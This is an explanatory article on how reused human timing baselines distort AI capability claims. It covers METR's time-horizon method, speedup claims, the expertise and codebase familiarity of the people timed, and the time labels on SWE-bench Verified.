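# Pitfalls of reusing historical human baselines in AI capability evaluations

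## How a stored human timing becomes a claim about AI

A human baseline is a record of how well or how fast people did a task, which evaluators compare with an AI system's performance on the same task. Some baselines are scores, such as the share of exam questions that a group of graduates got right, and others are durations. When a company announces that its model works eleven times faster than a professional, or a research group reports that a model can do jobs that take people a day, someone must have timed people doing the work or guessed how long they would need.

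The human timing is usually older than the model. An evaluator pays a group of people to attempt a set of tasks, stores one duration for each task, and compares later models with those durations, often for a year or more, without timing people again. This practice, called reuse, saves a lot of money and has scientific advantages. But it also makes it easy to treat the stored duration as a fact about the task, like the number of lines in a file, when the duration depends just as much on who did the work and under what conditions.

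### From recruitment to a single number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit METR, is a well-documented case. It uses 170 tasks from three sets: HCAST (97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours), RE-Bench (seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each) and SWAA (66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds). One task asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another, where the programmer has to infer the conversion rules from examples. Its human time, the single duration that evaluators assign to a task after a fairly long process, is 56 minutes.

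The first step is recruiting people to attempt the tasks. For the longer tasks, METR hired contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR wanted people who would naturally be expected to do the tasks. He explained that times from random people off the street wouldn't be very informative, because those people don't do this work in the real world. A baseline participant is a person whose attempt goes into a human baseline.

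The participants generally got the same instructions as the AI agents and worked on the same platform. An agent is a model plus software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR recorded the participants' screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating. It paid bonuses for success, and further bonuses for finishing faster than other participants.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A stored time of ten minutes may therefore include five minutes of reading. This overhead would have dominated the measured times for the SWAA tasks, so METR's own employees did those in a custom web app, with a timer that started after the general instructions and stopped at the answer. As a result,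 the suite uses two different rules for what the timer covers.

A program in the task environment then scores each attempt. If the score isn't simply pass or fail, the task's designers set a threshold for success. On HCAST, only successful attempts count towards the human time. On HCAST and RE-Bench combined, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and on SWAA, 236 of 249 did. All the attempts together took 2,529 hours.

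METR then combines the successful times for a task by taking their geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. Successes of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so a few people take far longer than the rest and would dominate an ordinary average. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors wrote that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher, and that different conventions for human baselines could shift the final results by more than a factor of 1.25.

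Some tasks have no usable successful attempt, so somebody estimates how long a human would take. The original suite had 21 such tasks. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 29% of which have estimated times, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside analysis by two statisticians at Berkeley. The tasks with measured times typically had about four attempts each. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger suite, reports measured times for 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

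This process produces one number per task, and the analysis leaves out the spread between participants, the failures and the guesswork behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR's original calculation treats the human time as precisely known.

METR at least publishes its procedure, while many benchmark developers publish very little about theirs. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and only one stated a time constraint for the people involved.

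### Three claims that rest on the stored number

The simplest claim is a speedup, which is the human time divided by the time the AI, or a person using AI, takes to reach the same result. If people need six hours and the model needs half an hour, the speedup is 12.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, for example, reports that the model produced outputs for GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed of expert professionals and at under 1% of the cost. GDPval tests well-specified knowledge work in 44 occupations. The speed and cost estimates rest on "historical metrics", which seems to mean that OpenAI reused existing human baselines. Expert judges rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons and preferred the professional's in the other 29.1%. A ratio of times over all the outputs therefore includes work that the judges thought worse, so it may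 not compare times for the same result.

Evaluators can avoid stored timings by running both sides of the comparison in the same study. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older one, a 1.8x speedup.

The second kind of claim, a score at equal time, compares how much people and models get done in a fixed duration. In RE-Bench, for example, participants were told to get the best score they could in eight hours. To include these tasks alongside their others, Kwa and colleagues gave each a human time of eight hours and counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An error in this kind of baseline makes the success threshold too high or too low, rather than distorting a ratio of times. For instance,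 the RE-Bench participants could use AI tools, and the paper warns that this may have raised the human scores.

The third claim, the time horizon, takes more explaining. It is the human time of tasks that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR runs a model several times on every task, notes successes and failures, and fits a curve:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

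- p(success) is the probability that the model completes a given task.
- t is the task's human time, straight from the stored baseline.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, which the fit has to find.
- β is a positive number, also found by the fit, that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

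If a task's human time t equals the model's horizon h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t) raised to the power β. For a model with a two-hour horizon and β = 1, the odds are 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on an eight-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task. A β near 1 is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

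The fit also gives each task from a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that a big family of near-duplicates doesn't dominate the result. It assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. On their reading, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten.

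A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, in units of human time. It doesn't measure how fast the model works or how long it can keep working. The calculation leaves out the time the AI takes, so of two models with a two-hour horizon, one could finish its two-hour tasks in five minutes and the other in five hours. Nobody can therefore work out a speedup from a time horizon alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but METR doesn't publish their exact times because these vary so much with the provider and the setup. Confusion about what a time horizon measures seems to be common. MIT Technology Review remarked in November 2026 that people had often misinterpreted METR's chart of horizons because of its complex measures, as relayed in Newsroom America's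 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A model with a two-hour horizon may have a much better or worse than even chance of completing a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

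### How errors enter the claim

A speedup is a fraction with the human time on top, so whatever is wrong with the human time is wrong with the speedup, in the same proportion. To see where the errors come from, it helps to compare the stored time with the relevant time: how long the task would take the people whom the claim is about, today, under the conditions that the claim implies. Because the errors are mostly factors ("twice as slow", "a third quicker"), they add up neatly as logarithms:

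log(stored time) = log(relevant time) + E + C + I + L + D + ε

A positive term means that the stored time is too long and flatters the AI. A negative term works against the AI.

- E is expertise. It is positive if the baseline participants were less skilled than the people in the claim, and negative if they were more skilled.
- C is context, meaning prior knowledge of the particular codebase or problem, as distinct from general professional skill. Participants who come to a project cold usually need longer, so C tends to be positive.
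- I is incentives. Pay by the hour may slow people down, while a bonus for speed may hurry them.
- L is time limits, together with the treatment of people who ran out of time or gave up. If only the quick finishers count, L is negative.
- D is change since collection: a revised task, or better tools for the people who do such work now.
- ε is noise, the luck of which few individuals took part and what sort of day they had.

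The equation is a bookkeeping device more than a theory. Its terms can interact (a weak programmer may lose more from an unfamiliar codebase than a strong one does), and nobody knows most of their values exactly. Still, it shows that adding participants from the same pool reduces ε but not E or C. If individual log times vary with a standard deviation of s, the average of n people varies with s/√n, so averaging four participants halves the noise of using one. Timing a hundred contractors who have never seen the codebase gives a very precise estimate for such contractors, but it doesn't show how long someone who knows the codebase would take.

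The size of each term also depends on the claim. METR advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as tasks that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. For a claim about freelancers, C may be close to zero. If the claim is instead about engineers who have maintained the project for years but uses the same stored number, C is positive and could be large.

In a hypothetical case, the stored human time for fixing a bug is six hours. A new model fixes it in 30 minutes, and its developer announces a speedup of 12 over a software company's own engineers. But the baseline participants had never seen the code, which doubled their time, and they were less experienced than the company's staff, which added another 50%. An engineer at the company would therefore need 6 / (2 × 1.5) = 2 hours, and the speedup is 4. The two errors, both plausible in size, together triple the claimed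 speedup. In natural logarithms, the stored time of 1.79 is the sum of 0.69 for the relevant time, 0.69 for unfamiliarity with the code, and 0.41 for lower expertise.

Errors can also hide each other. Suppose the participants had faced a time limit, and excluding those who exceeded it had cut the average by a third. The stored time would be four hours and the announced speedup 8, which is closer to the truth only because this third error cancels the second.

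Errors in stored human times affect time horizons in much the same way. METR's equation depends only on the difference between log h (the horizon) and log t (the human time), so if every stored time in the suite is 1.5 times too long, the fit produces the same curve with a horizon 1.5 times too long. If the errors vary from task to task, the effect is harder to predict.

The AI measurements have errors too, but an evaluator can repeat them fairly easily. METR runs each agent six times per task, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs. In theory that takes about a day, but in practice an evaluation takes at least a week or two, much of it spent on restarts and checking for cheating. Repeating the human measurements would be much harder because they took 2,529 hours of skilled work.

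### Why evaluators reuse timings anyway

The most obvious reason to reuse human baselines is money. Rein guessed in the AXRP interview that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Designing the tasks still cost more at that point, but Rein expected the balance to shift as tasks stretched to weeks or months. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and, by one estimate, cost more than a million dollars, or a little over $300 an hour. That covers two attempts per task. Getting two successes per task could cost far more, because the success rate on METR's longer tasks was often below 50%.

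As models improve, evaluators increasingly need these tasks. METR has warned since May 2026 that its suite of 228 tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update that followed in November, added tasks that would take people far longer, and Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. If evaluators timed people again for every model release, they would probably test very few models and would publish the results late.

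The better argument for reuse is comparability. If an evaluator timed a new group of people for each model, a difference between two models' results might come from the models or from the groups, and it would be hard to tell which. Using one stored baseline avoids this problem. If the human time for a task is T, and two models take times A and B, their speedups are T/A and T/B, and the ratio between the speedups is B/A. T cancels out, along with any error in it. The ratio between two models' horizons is also unaffected if all the stored times are off by one common factor. This is presumably why the January 2026 note for METR said that consistency mattered most when choosing among several defensible conventions for human baselines.

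METR's move to a larger task suite shows why models' time horizons should be compared only on the same suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, changing the human times for 26 of them. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of these shifts came from the new mix of tasks and chance variation between runs, not from the revised human times alone, but anyone comparing GPT-5's new figure with GPT-4's old one would have badly misjudged the gap. METR dealt with this by re-estimating 14 models on the new suite. It left out another 19, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

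Reusing human times is sound for ranking models and fairly sound for tracking their progress. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% however the human times varied. But the human time, T, cancels out only when the comparison is between machines measured against the same people. A claim such as "12 times faster than an engineer" still depends on which engineer the evaluator timed.

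## The expertise of the people who were timed

The human baseline depends on whom the evaluator recruits. Specialists finish tasks faster than beginners, so every later model looks slower when compared with specialists' times than with beginners' times.

### METR's participants

METR says that its contractors average about five years of relevant experience, that those who did software tasks had more experience than the others, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Nathan Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay in the AI publication Transformer, that METR found people for HCAST mainly through its employees' professional networks. 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each.

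Kwa and colleagues think the people in this pool are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make their times shorter than an average engineer's. In its January 2026 note, METR said that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster still. E in the equation above is therefore negative for a claim about ordinary engineers and positive for a claim about an AI lab's own staff, although both claims use the same stored number. Neither text gives the size of either gap, so a reader can tell the direction of the error but not its size.

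An average of five years of experience also doesn't show how well each person fits each task. Someone with ten years in security may be a beginner at training models. METR tries to match people with suitable tasks, but Kwa and colleagues write that the matching is unlikely to be perfect. HCAST's developers, whom Witkin quotes, acknowledged that participants sometimes got tasks only loosely related to their expertise.

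### Different people along one curve

METR fits one curve to tasks that take from a second to more than a day, but the human times come from different groups of people. METR's own employees did each of the seconds-long tasks three or four times, and METR dropped five of its 71 candidate tasks because more than one employee had failed them. Contractors timed most of the tasks between a minute and several hours. For the longest tasks, METR relies mostly on estimates.

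If the employees are faster than the contractors, the shortest tasks look shorter than they would if contractors had done them. This hardly matters for recent models. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) found that leaving out the employees' tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%. It matters a little more for long-run growth. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and that of o3 (2025) at 110 minutes, a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings. If contractors would have needed twice as long as the employees on the short tasks, GPT-2's horizon would be about four seconds, and there would be one fewer doubling.

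Kwa and colleagues also saw a jump in models' success rates between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. The change in who was timed may contribute to it, but the type of task and the timing rule change at the same point, and analysts can't separate these causes with the data. They can avoid this mixture by using fewer tasks. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper, uses only the 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with measured human times, which excludes both the employees' timings and the estimates.

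An estimate depends on expertise too, namely that of the person who imagines someone else doing the work. On tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the task's length. Experts may also lean in one direction. The developers of *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark built by former bankers, consultants and lawyers with 12.9 years' experience on average, had other experts do 96 of its tasks from scratch. The estimate for these tasks was 1.70 hours and the measured time 1.37, so the estimate was 24% too long. (The paper gives 33%, but that figure compares the measured time with the 1.82-hour estimate for the whole benchmark.)

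### What other benchmarks mean by an expert

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited far more selectively than METR. The benchmark tests how well a model designs machine learning experiments and interprets the results. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 researchers who had direct experience of their task's field and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each researcher got 4 to 16 hours of paid time to read up on the field and write a short literature review.

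The researchers and the models worked under the same conditions. Both described experiments to an AI coding agent, which ran them on a single high-end AI chip with a budget of 40 hours. The stored human figure therefore measures chip time, not the researchers' working time. If an expert needed 20 chip hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

At least two researchers attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That figure averages six runs per task, so it compares a typical run of the model with the best of about three specialists, which is a more demanding test than a comparison with an average participant. But each task's baseline is one person's attempt, and the interval, which comes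 from resampling tasks and runs, doesn't seem to account for chance in which specialists took part. More attempts would be expensive, because an expert run costs $9,123 on average. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that the participants' skill affects both the multipliers and how fast they appear to grow.

Two biology benchmarks set lower bars, though they too can truthfully report an "expert baseline". *ABC-Bench* (2026), which covers tasks relevant to biosecurity, required a year of laboratory work with DNA, two years of Python, and either a PhD in molecular or computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Its developers checked résumés and used the experts' mean score as the baseline. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests the use of protein-design software, had 11 participants with a PhD or at least five years of equivalent experience. Its developers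 preferred people who had already used such tools, but only seven of the 11 had.

### How much people differ

Professionals work at different paces on METR's tasks, so three or four timings per task may be too few. In its March 2026 analysis, METR took the tasks with several successful attempts and modelled each attempt's duration as the task's "true" length multiplied by a random factor. The natural logarithm of that factor had a standard deviation of 0.78, which puts 80% of attempts within roughly a factor of three of the true length.

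With that much variation, two successful participants picked at random would typically differ by a factor of about two on the same task. Someone slower than 90% of successful participants would need about seven times as long as someone faster than 90% of them. Even a human time based on four successes has a one in five chance of being wrong by a factor of more than 1.6, not counting any error from recruiting the wrong kind of person.

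The random factor includes luck as well as skill, so differences between people explain only part of the spread. But METR could only measure the spread among people who succeeded, which probably makes it look smaller than it is.

Times on other tasks vary much less. For *SkillLens* (2026), 20 people did the same task, diagnosing and improving the reusable instructions that guide an AI agent. Ten had a new tool and ten did not, and nine in each group finished. Those with the tool took 16 to 34 minutes and those without it took 26 to 40, so the slowest finisher took about twice as long as the fastest with the tool and one and a half times as long without it. A single short task probably leaves less room for differences than METR's mixture of programming, machine learning and security. Evaluators who want to know the spread on their own benchmark will have to measure it.

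### Mean, geometric mean or best attempt

When people's times vary this much, the choice of which number to store matters a lot. Suppose five participants finish a task in 20, 45, 60, 80 and 180 minutes, a spread close to the one METR found, and a model finishes it in 10 minutes.

| Stored figure | Human time | Model's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest attempt | 20 minutes | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 60 minutes | 6 |
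| Arithmetic mean | 77 minutes | 7.7 |

The arithmetic mean here is 28% above the geometric mean, mostly because one person took three hours. METR reports a similar gap, about 25%, for its own data. If times are log-normal, the arithmetic mean is expected to exceed the geometric mean by a factor of roughly exp(s²(1 − 1/n)/2), where s is the standard deviation of the log times and n is the number of timings. With s = 0.78 and n = 4, that factor is 1.26.

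The right figure depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how many staff hours a model would save over hundreds of tasks needs the arithmetic mean, because it pays for the slow attempts too. The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical participant needs, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted models' success better. The fastest attempt shows only whether the model can beat the best person the evaluator could find.

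A best-attempt baseline also gets harder to beat as the evaluator recruits more people. If completion times had METR's spread and a geometric mean of 60 minutes, the fastest of two participants would typically take about 39 minutes, the fastest of three 31, and the fastest of ten 18. The geometric mean would stay near 60 however many people took part. Two benchmarks that report "best human" results may therefore set quite different standards, even if their participants came from the same pool.

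The choice of which person's attempt to keep can also decide whether the human or the model comes out ahead. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which models build AI agents for business users, two people other than the task's author attempted each task with help from an AI coding assistant. The model-driven agent trailed the stronger person on most tasks, and on three of them it did no better than either person. The developers published both human attempts and concluded that neither side was consistently ahead. If they had kept only the better attempt, the agent would have lost on most tasks.

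The choice seems to matter less for the growth of time horizons. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with the best time for each task, the worst time, and only the participants whose ability they were very confident in. They describe the results as largely robust to these changes.

### Stronger people on harder tasks

METR counts only successful attempts, so the group of people whose times make up the baseline can change as the tasks get harder. If stronger participants are more likely to succeed, they make up more of that group.

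Suppose the stronger half of the participants finish an easy task in 30 minutes and the weaker half finish it in 90. The geometric mean is 52 minutes. A harder task would take everyone four times as long, which is two hours for the stronger half and six for the weaker half, but the weaker half fail or give up. The recorded time is then two hours, because only successful attempts count. The harder task appears to be only 2.3 times as long as the easy one, instead of four.

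*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies this reasoning to METR's data. Different people seem to have succeeded at different tasks, so the essay treats the human times as an average over METR's top participants. Weaker participants would have needed longer, so the stored times understate how long the tasks take the whole pool, and the models' horizons are too short. Kwa and colleagues expect a bias in the same direction and have less confidence in the times for the longest tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tries to correct for this bias by treating a low human success rate as a sign that a task is longer than the successful times alone suggest.

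In its March 2026 analysis, however, METR found a bias that works the other way. When recorded times are noisy, the longest ones tend to be those that noise pushed up, so most of them are probably overestimates. METR did not model failed attempts in that analysis, so it is unclear which bias is larger.

The essay also proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's participants. GPT-5 reached about 4.5 hours on this measure, compared with 2.3 on METR's own. But the result then depends on the participants' skill in a second way, through their success rate. The essay's fitted curve puts their chance of success on a 16-hour task at 22%. Using that curve, the essay projected that models would overtake the participants at every task length by September 2026. With a hypothetical pool that succeeds 80% of the time, the projected date moved to April 2027.

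### Witkin's criticism and METR's position

Witkin thinks the problems with the pool, mainly the sampling, make the whole graph of time horizons useless. METR has around three successful timings per task, from people in one professional network, and presents the result as how long tasks take "humans". Many of the timings come from the same individuals, so they aren't independent, and the confidence intervals around the trend treat the human times as fixed. Witkin also argues that the times are too long, because the participants lacked expertise in the particular tasks and earned an hourly rate.

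Witkin argues that timing more specialists would probably reduce the times for long tasks by a larger factor than the times for short ones. Very short tasks can't get much shorter whoever does them, but a specialist might finish a long task in a fraction of the recorded time. The range of human times would then shrink, and growth would look slower. The usual defence of the growth rate assumes that all the times are too long by the same factor, in which case the rate would be unaffected.

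METR gave no comment before the essay appeared. In a January 2026 note that answers criticism in general and doesn't name Witkin, METR concedes that horizons are imprecise but defends the trend. It reports that adding random noise to the human times had minimal effect. It also argues that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. But the note includes a concern from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error there could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

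A rough calculation supports METR on the size of the effect, though the effect isn't trivial. Suppose specialists and METR's participants are equally fast on one-minute tasks, specialists are four times faster on eight-hour tasks, and the gap grows steadily with the logarithm of task length in between. A doubling time of seven months would then become about nine months. In the comments on the Transformer essay, a reader objected that the graph must contain some information, and Witkin answered that the proper update from it was zero. That answer goes too far, because errors of a factor of four or five, even ones that vary with task length, can't produce growth from seconds to hours.

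Witkin's objection to the word "humans" is much harder to answer, but a random sample of software engineers wouldn't resolve it either. If METR's participants are more skilled than average, as Kwa and colleagues believe, a random sample could well be slower, which would make the models look better. Witkin expects shorter times because the sample would include more people with the relevant specialism. Those specialists would only help if the evaluator also matched them to the right tasks, as an employer normally would. Randomly sampled engineers and matched specialists represent different populations, and METR's contractors fall somewhere between them.

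### Faster than whom?

Every claim about a model's speed relative to humans has to specify who was timed, and "experts" is too vague. The word covers both a biologist with two years of Python in *ABC-Bench* and a corporate lawyer with more than a decade of practice in *APEX-Agents*. A usable description includes the participants' occupation and experience, whether they specialise in that kind of task, and whether the figure is for a typical attempt or the best one. For the model in the table above, "six times faster than a typical contractor with five years' experience" and "twice as fast as the quickest of five contractors" could both be true. The five timings don't support "six times faster than a human expert", because they don't cover experts outside that group.

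## Familiarity with the task and the codebase

Two engineers with the same job title and ten years of experience can need very different times to fix the same bug if one of them wrote the surrounding code. Unlike general skill, knowledge of a project's context doesn't carry over from one job to the next. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a software package's maintainer. When a new bug comes in, the maintainer can guess the cause from earlier bugs, find the right file quickly, and judge from the organisation's priorities whether a quick patch will do. An outsider has to work all of this out first, even if the outsider is the better programmer.

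METR designed its tasks to need little context, so that contractors could do them from written instructions. Most paid programming needs more context. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues describe a small experiment METR ran on how much time context saves.

### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

METR took five recent issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of its internal code repositories. Its staff had to do this work anyway. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so METR split it, which made six tasks. METR recorded how long the maintainers took and also gave four of the tasks to outside contractors.

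Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would grade a colleague's. A solution got 1 if they could merge it (accept it into the codebase) as it stood, 0.75 if it had small flaws but was good enough to merge, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
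| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9, first part | 235 min | – | – | – |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | – |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. That range comes from four comparisons, three of them on issues that took a maintainer five minutes. On the second part of issue 9, the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. On issue 8, the contractor's solution still wasn't ready to merge after nearly two hours, so the ratio for a correct solution is higher than 5.7.

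The ratios probably also reflect some difference in general skill, because METR's own staff may be better programmers than the contractors. But two successful participants in METR's pool typically differ by a factor of about two on the same task, and three of these ratios are 14 or more, so most of the gap probably comes from familiarity with the task and the codebase. The full text of issue 8, for instance, was one sentence about a statistical procedure that "does not reweight runs". A maintainer would know which procedure, where to find it and what the weights should be.

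If an AI system fixes issue 1 correctly in 10 minutes, it is 8 times as fast as the contractor and half as fast as the maintainer. The first figure is more relevant to a firm that has inherited code its staff don't understand, and the second to a firm whose maintainer is available. The second firm also has to check the AI's work. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution, so on a five-minute issue, checking could use up most of the time saved even if the AI worked instantly. Having contractors check the work instead wouldn't help much, because they took 8 minutes and agreed with each other far less often than the maintainers did.

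The contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, so the differences vary much less than the ratios. The contractors seem to have spent a roughly fixed 80 minutes finding their way around the project and its tools, rather than taking a constant multiple of the maintainers' time. If so, a contractor would have needed about 315 minutes for the part of issue 9 that took the maintainer 235, which is only a third longer. Four comparisons are too few to establish this, and on long tasks a newcomer may lose extra time by misunderstanding the design. But the pattern is a reason not to correct a whole baseline with one factor. The geometric mean of the four ratios is 12, and dividing the human time for an eight-hour task by 12 would probably greatly underestimate a maintainer's time.

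### Why models kept pace with contractors

METR also ran GPT-4o, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 on the six tasks. The models' success rates were roughly what one would predict from the contractors' times, and well below what one would predict from the maintainers' times.

Issue 11 is the clearest example. It asked for simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93. The models failed all of their attempts, about 30 in total. With β = 1, METR's curve gives o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, an 89% success rate on five-minute tasks and a 30% success rate on 93-minute tasks. o1 failed all eight attempts, which would be somewhat unlikely for a 93-minute task and almost impossible for a five-minute one.

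This is probably because a model, much like a contractor, starts with the code and the text of the issue but without the project's history. A maintainer's five minutes don't include the months or years of earlier learning, which neither the contractor nor the model has had.

However, two models did better on some tasks than the contractors' times predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on all five attempts at the second part of issue 9, which took a contractor 69 minutes. The model's 29-minute horizon implies a 30% success rate on a task of that length. o1 averaged 0.85 on the same task and 0.875 on issue 1.

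Kwa and colleagues noticed that contractors often didn't know the project's tools, and asked questions like "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data files and the steps that process them). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the codebase as a whole. A contractor's time may therefore make a task look too hard for a model if the main obstacle is a tool the contractor doesn't know, and too easy if the main obstacle is keeping track of many files.

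A second complication with maintainers' times is the standard that the work has to meet. Knowing what a project expects beyond passing tests is also a kind of context. In an August research update, METR (2025) tested an AI agent on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, one with 8 million lines of code and the other with 100,000. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the solutions that METR reviewed was ready to merge. An agent with that success rate has a horizon of very roughly 50 minutes in maintainers' time if it only has to pass the tests, but if maintainers have to accept its work, the horizon is too short to measure with these issues.

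A 2025 blog post, *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that the paper should have gone further and concluded from the internal-repository experiment that it measures the wrong thing. Most developers know their codebase well, so to predict when AI will automate their jobs, the post says, evaluators need context-rich tasks and participants who have that context. Choosing tasks that need little context makes the comparison between people and models fair, but only for work where people can't use one of their main advantages.

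This is a fair objection to forecasts about jobs, but newcomers' times are still useful because, on METR's evidence, they better predict which tasks a model can complete. Maintainers' times are better for estimating what the model's help would be worth to an employer who already has maintainers. In a talk at an AI Engineer conference in 2025, METR's Joel Becker similarly treated experts who are new to a task and people deeply familiar with the work as separate baselines.

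People acquire context as they work. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. They think an AI that could handle month-long tasks might also pick up context on the job.

### The time labels on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and for about two years companies used it as a standard measure of their models' coding ability. An AI gets the code and the text of an issue and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. Each issue also comes with an estimate of how long a hypothetical engineer with a little context on the codebase would take to fix it.

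OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the labels were made. OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 issues, with three people judging each one. Their main job was to spot vague descriptions and unfair tests. They also rated difficulty by estimating how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write the code. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* give the full question. The annotators chose one of four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours.

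The annotators didn't have to solve the issues, and they had opened the original fix and studied its tests before estimating the time. That probably makes the work look quicker than it is, because a five-line change seems trivial once you have seen it. The estimates also exclude the hypothetical engineer's few hours of preparation, which would be most of the effort for a ten-minute fix. OpenAI pointed out that the estimates assume the engineer finds the solution, which a typical engineer sometimes wouldn't.

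Later descriptions of the labels are less precise. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, describe the imaginary engineer as "familiar with the codebase". Kwa and colleagues quote the original wording, but elsewhere they say that the labels are meant to represent how long a maintainer with a lot of context would take, which is much more context than an engineer would get from a few hours of reading.

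To check the labels, METR had its contractors do six of the tasks. It also converted each range to the geometric mean of its two ends, using one minute as the lower end of the shortest range and 16 hours as the upper end of the longest.

| Label | Share of tasks | Average lines changed | METR's single number | Contractors' times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 | 3.9 min | 8, 26, 67 and 84 min |
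| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 | 30 min | none |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 | 120 min | two tasks, each 2 to 3 hours |
| Over 4 hours | three tasks | – | 480 min | none |

Three of the four "under 15 minutes" tasks took much longer than 15 minutes. The geometric mean of the four times is 33 minutes, more than eight times the single figure METR uses for that range. On the two longer tasks, the contractors averaged 132 minutes, only 10% above METR's figure for their range.

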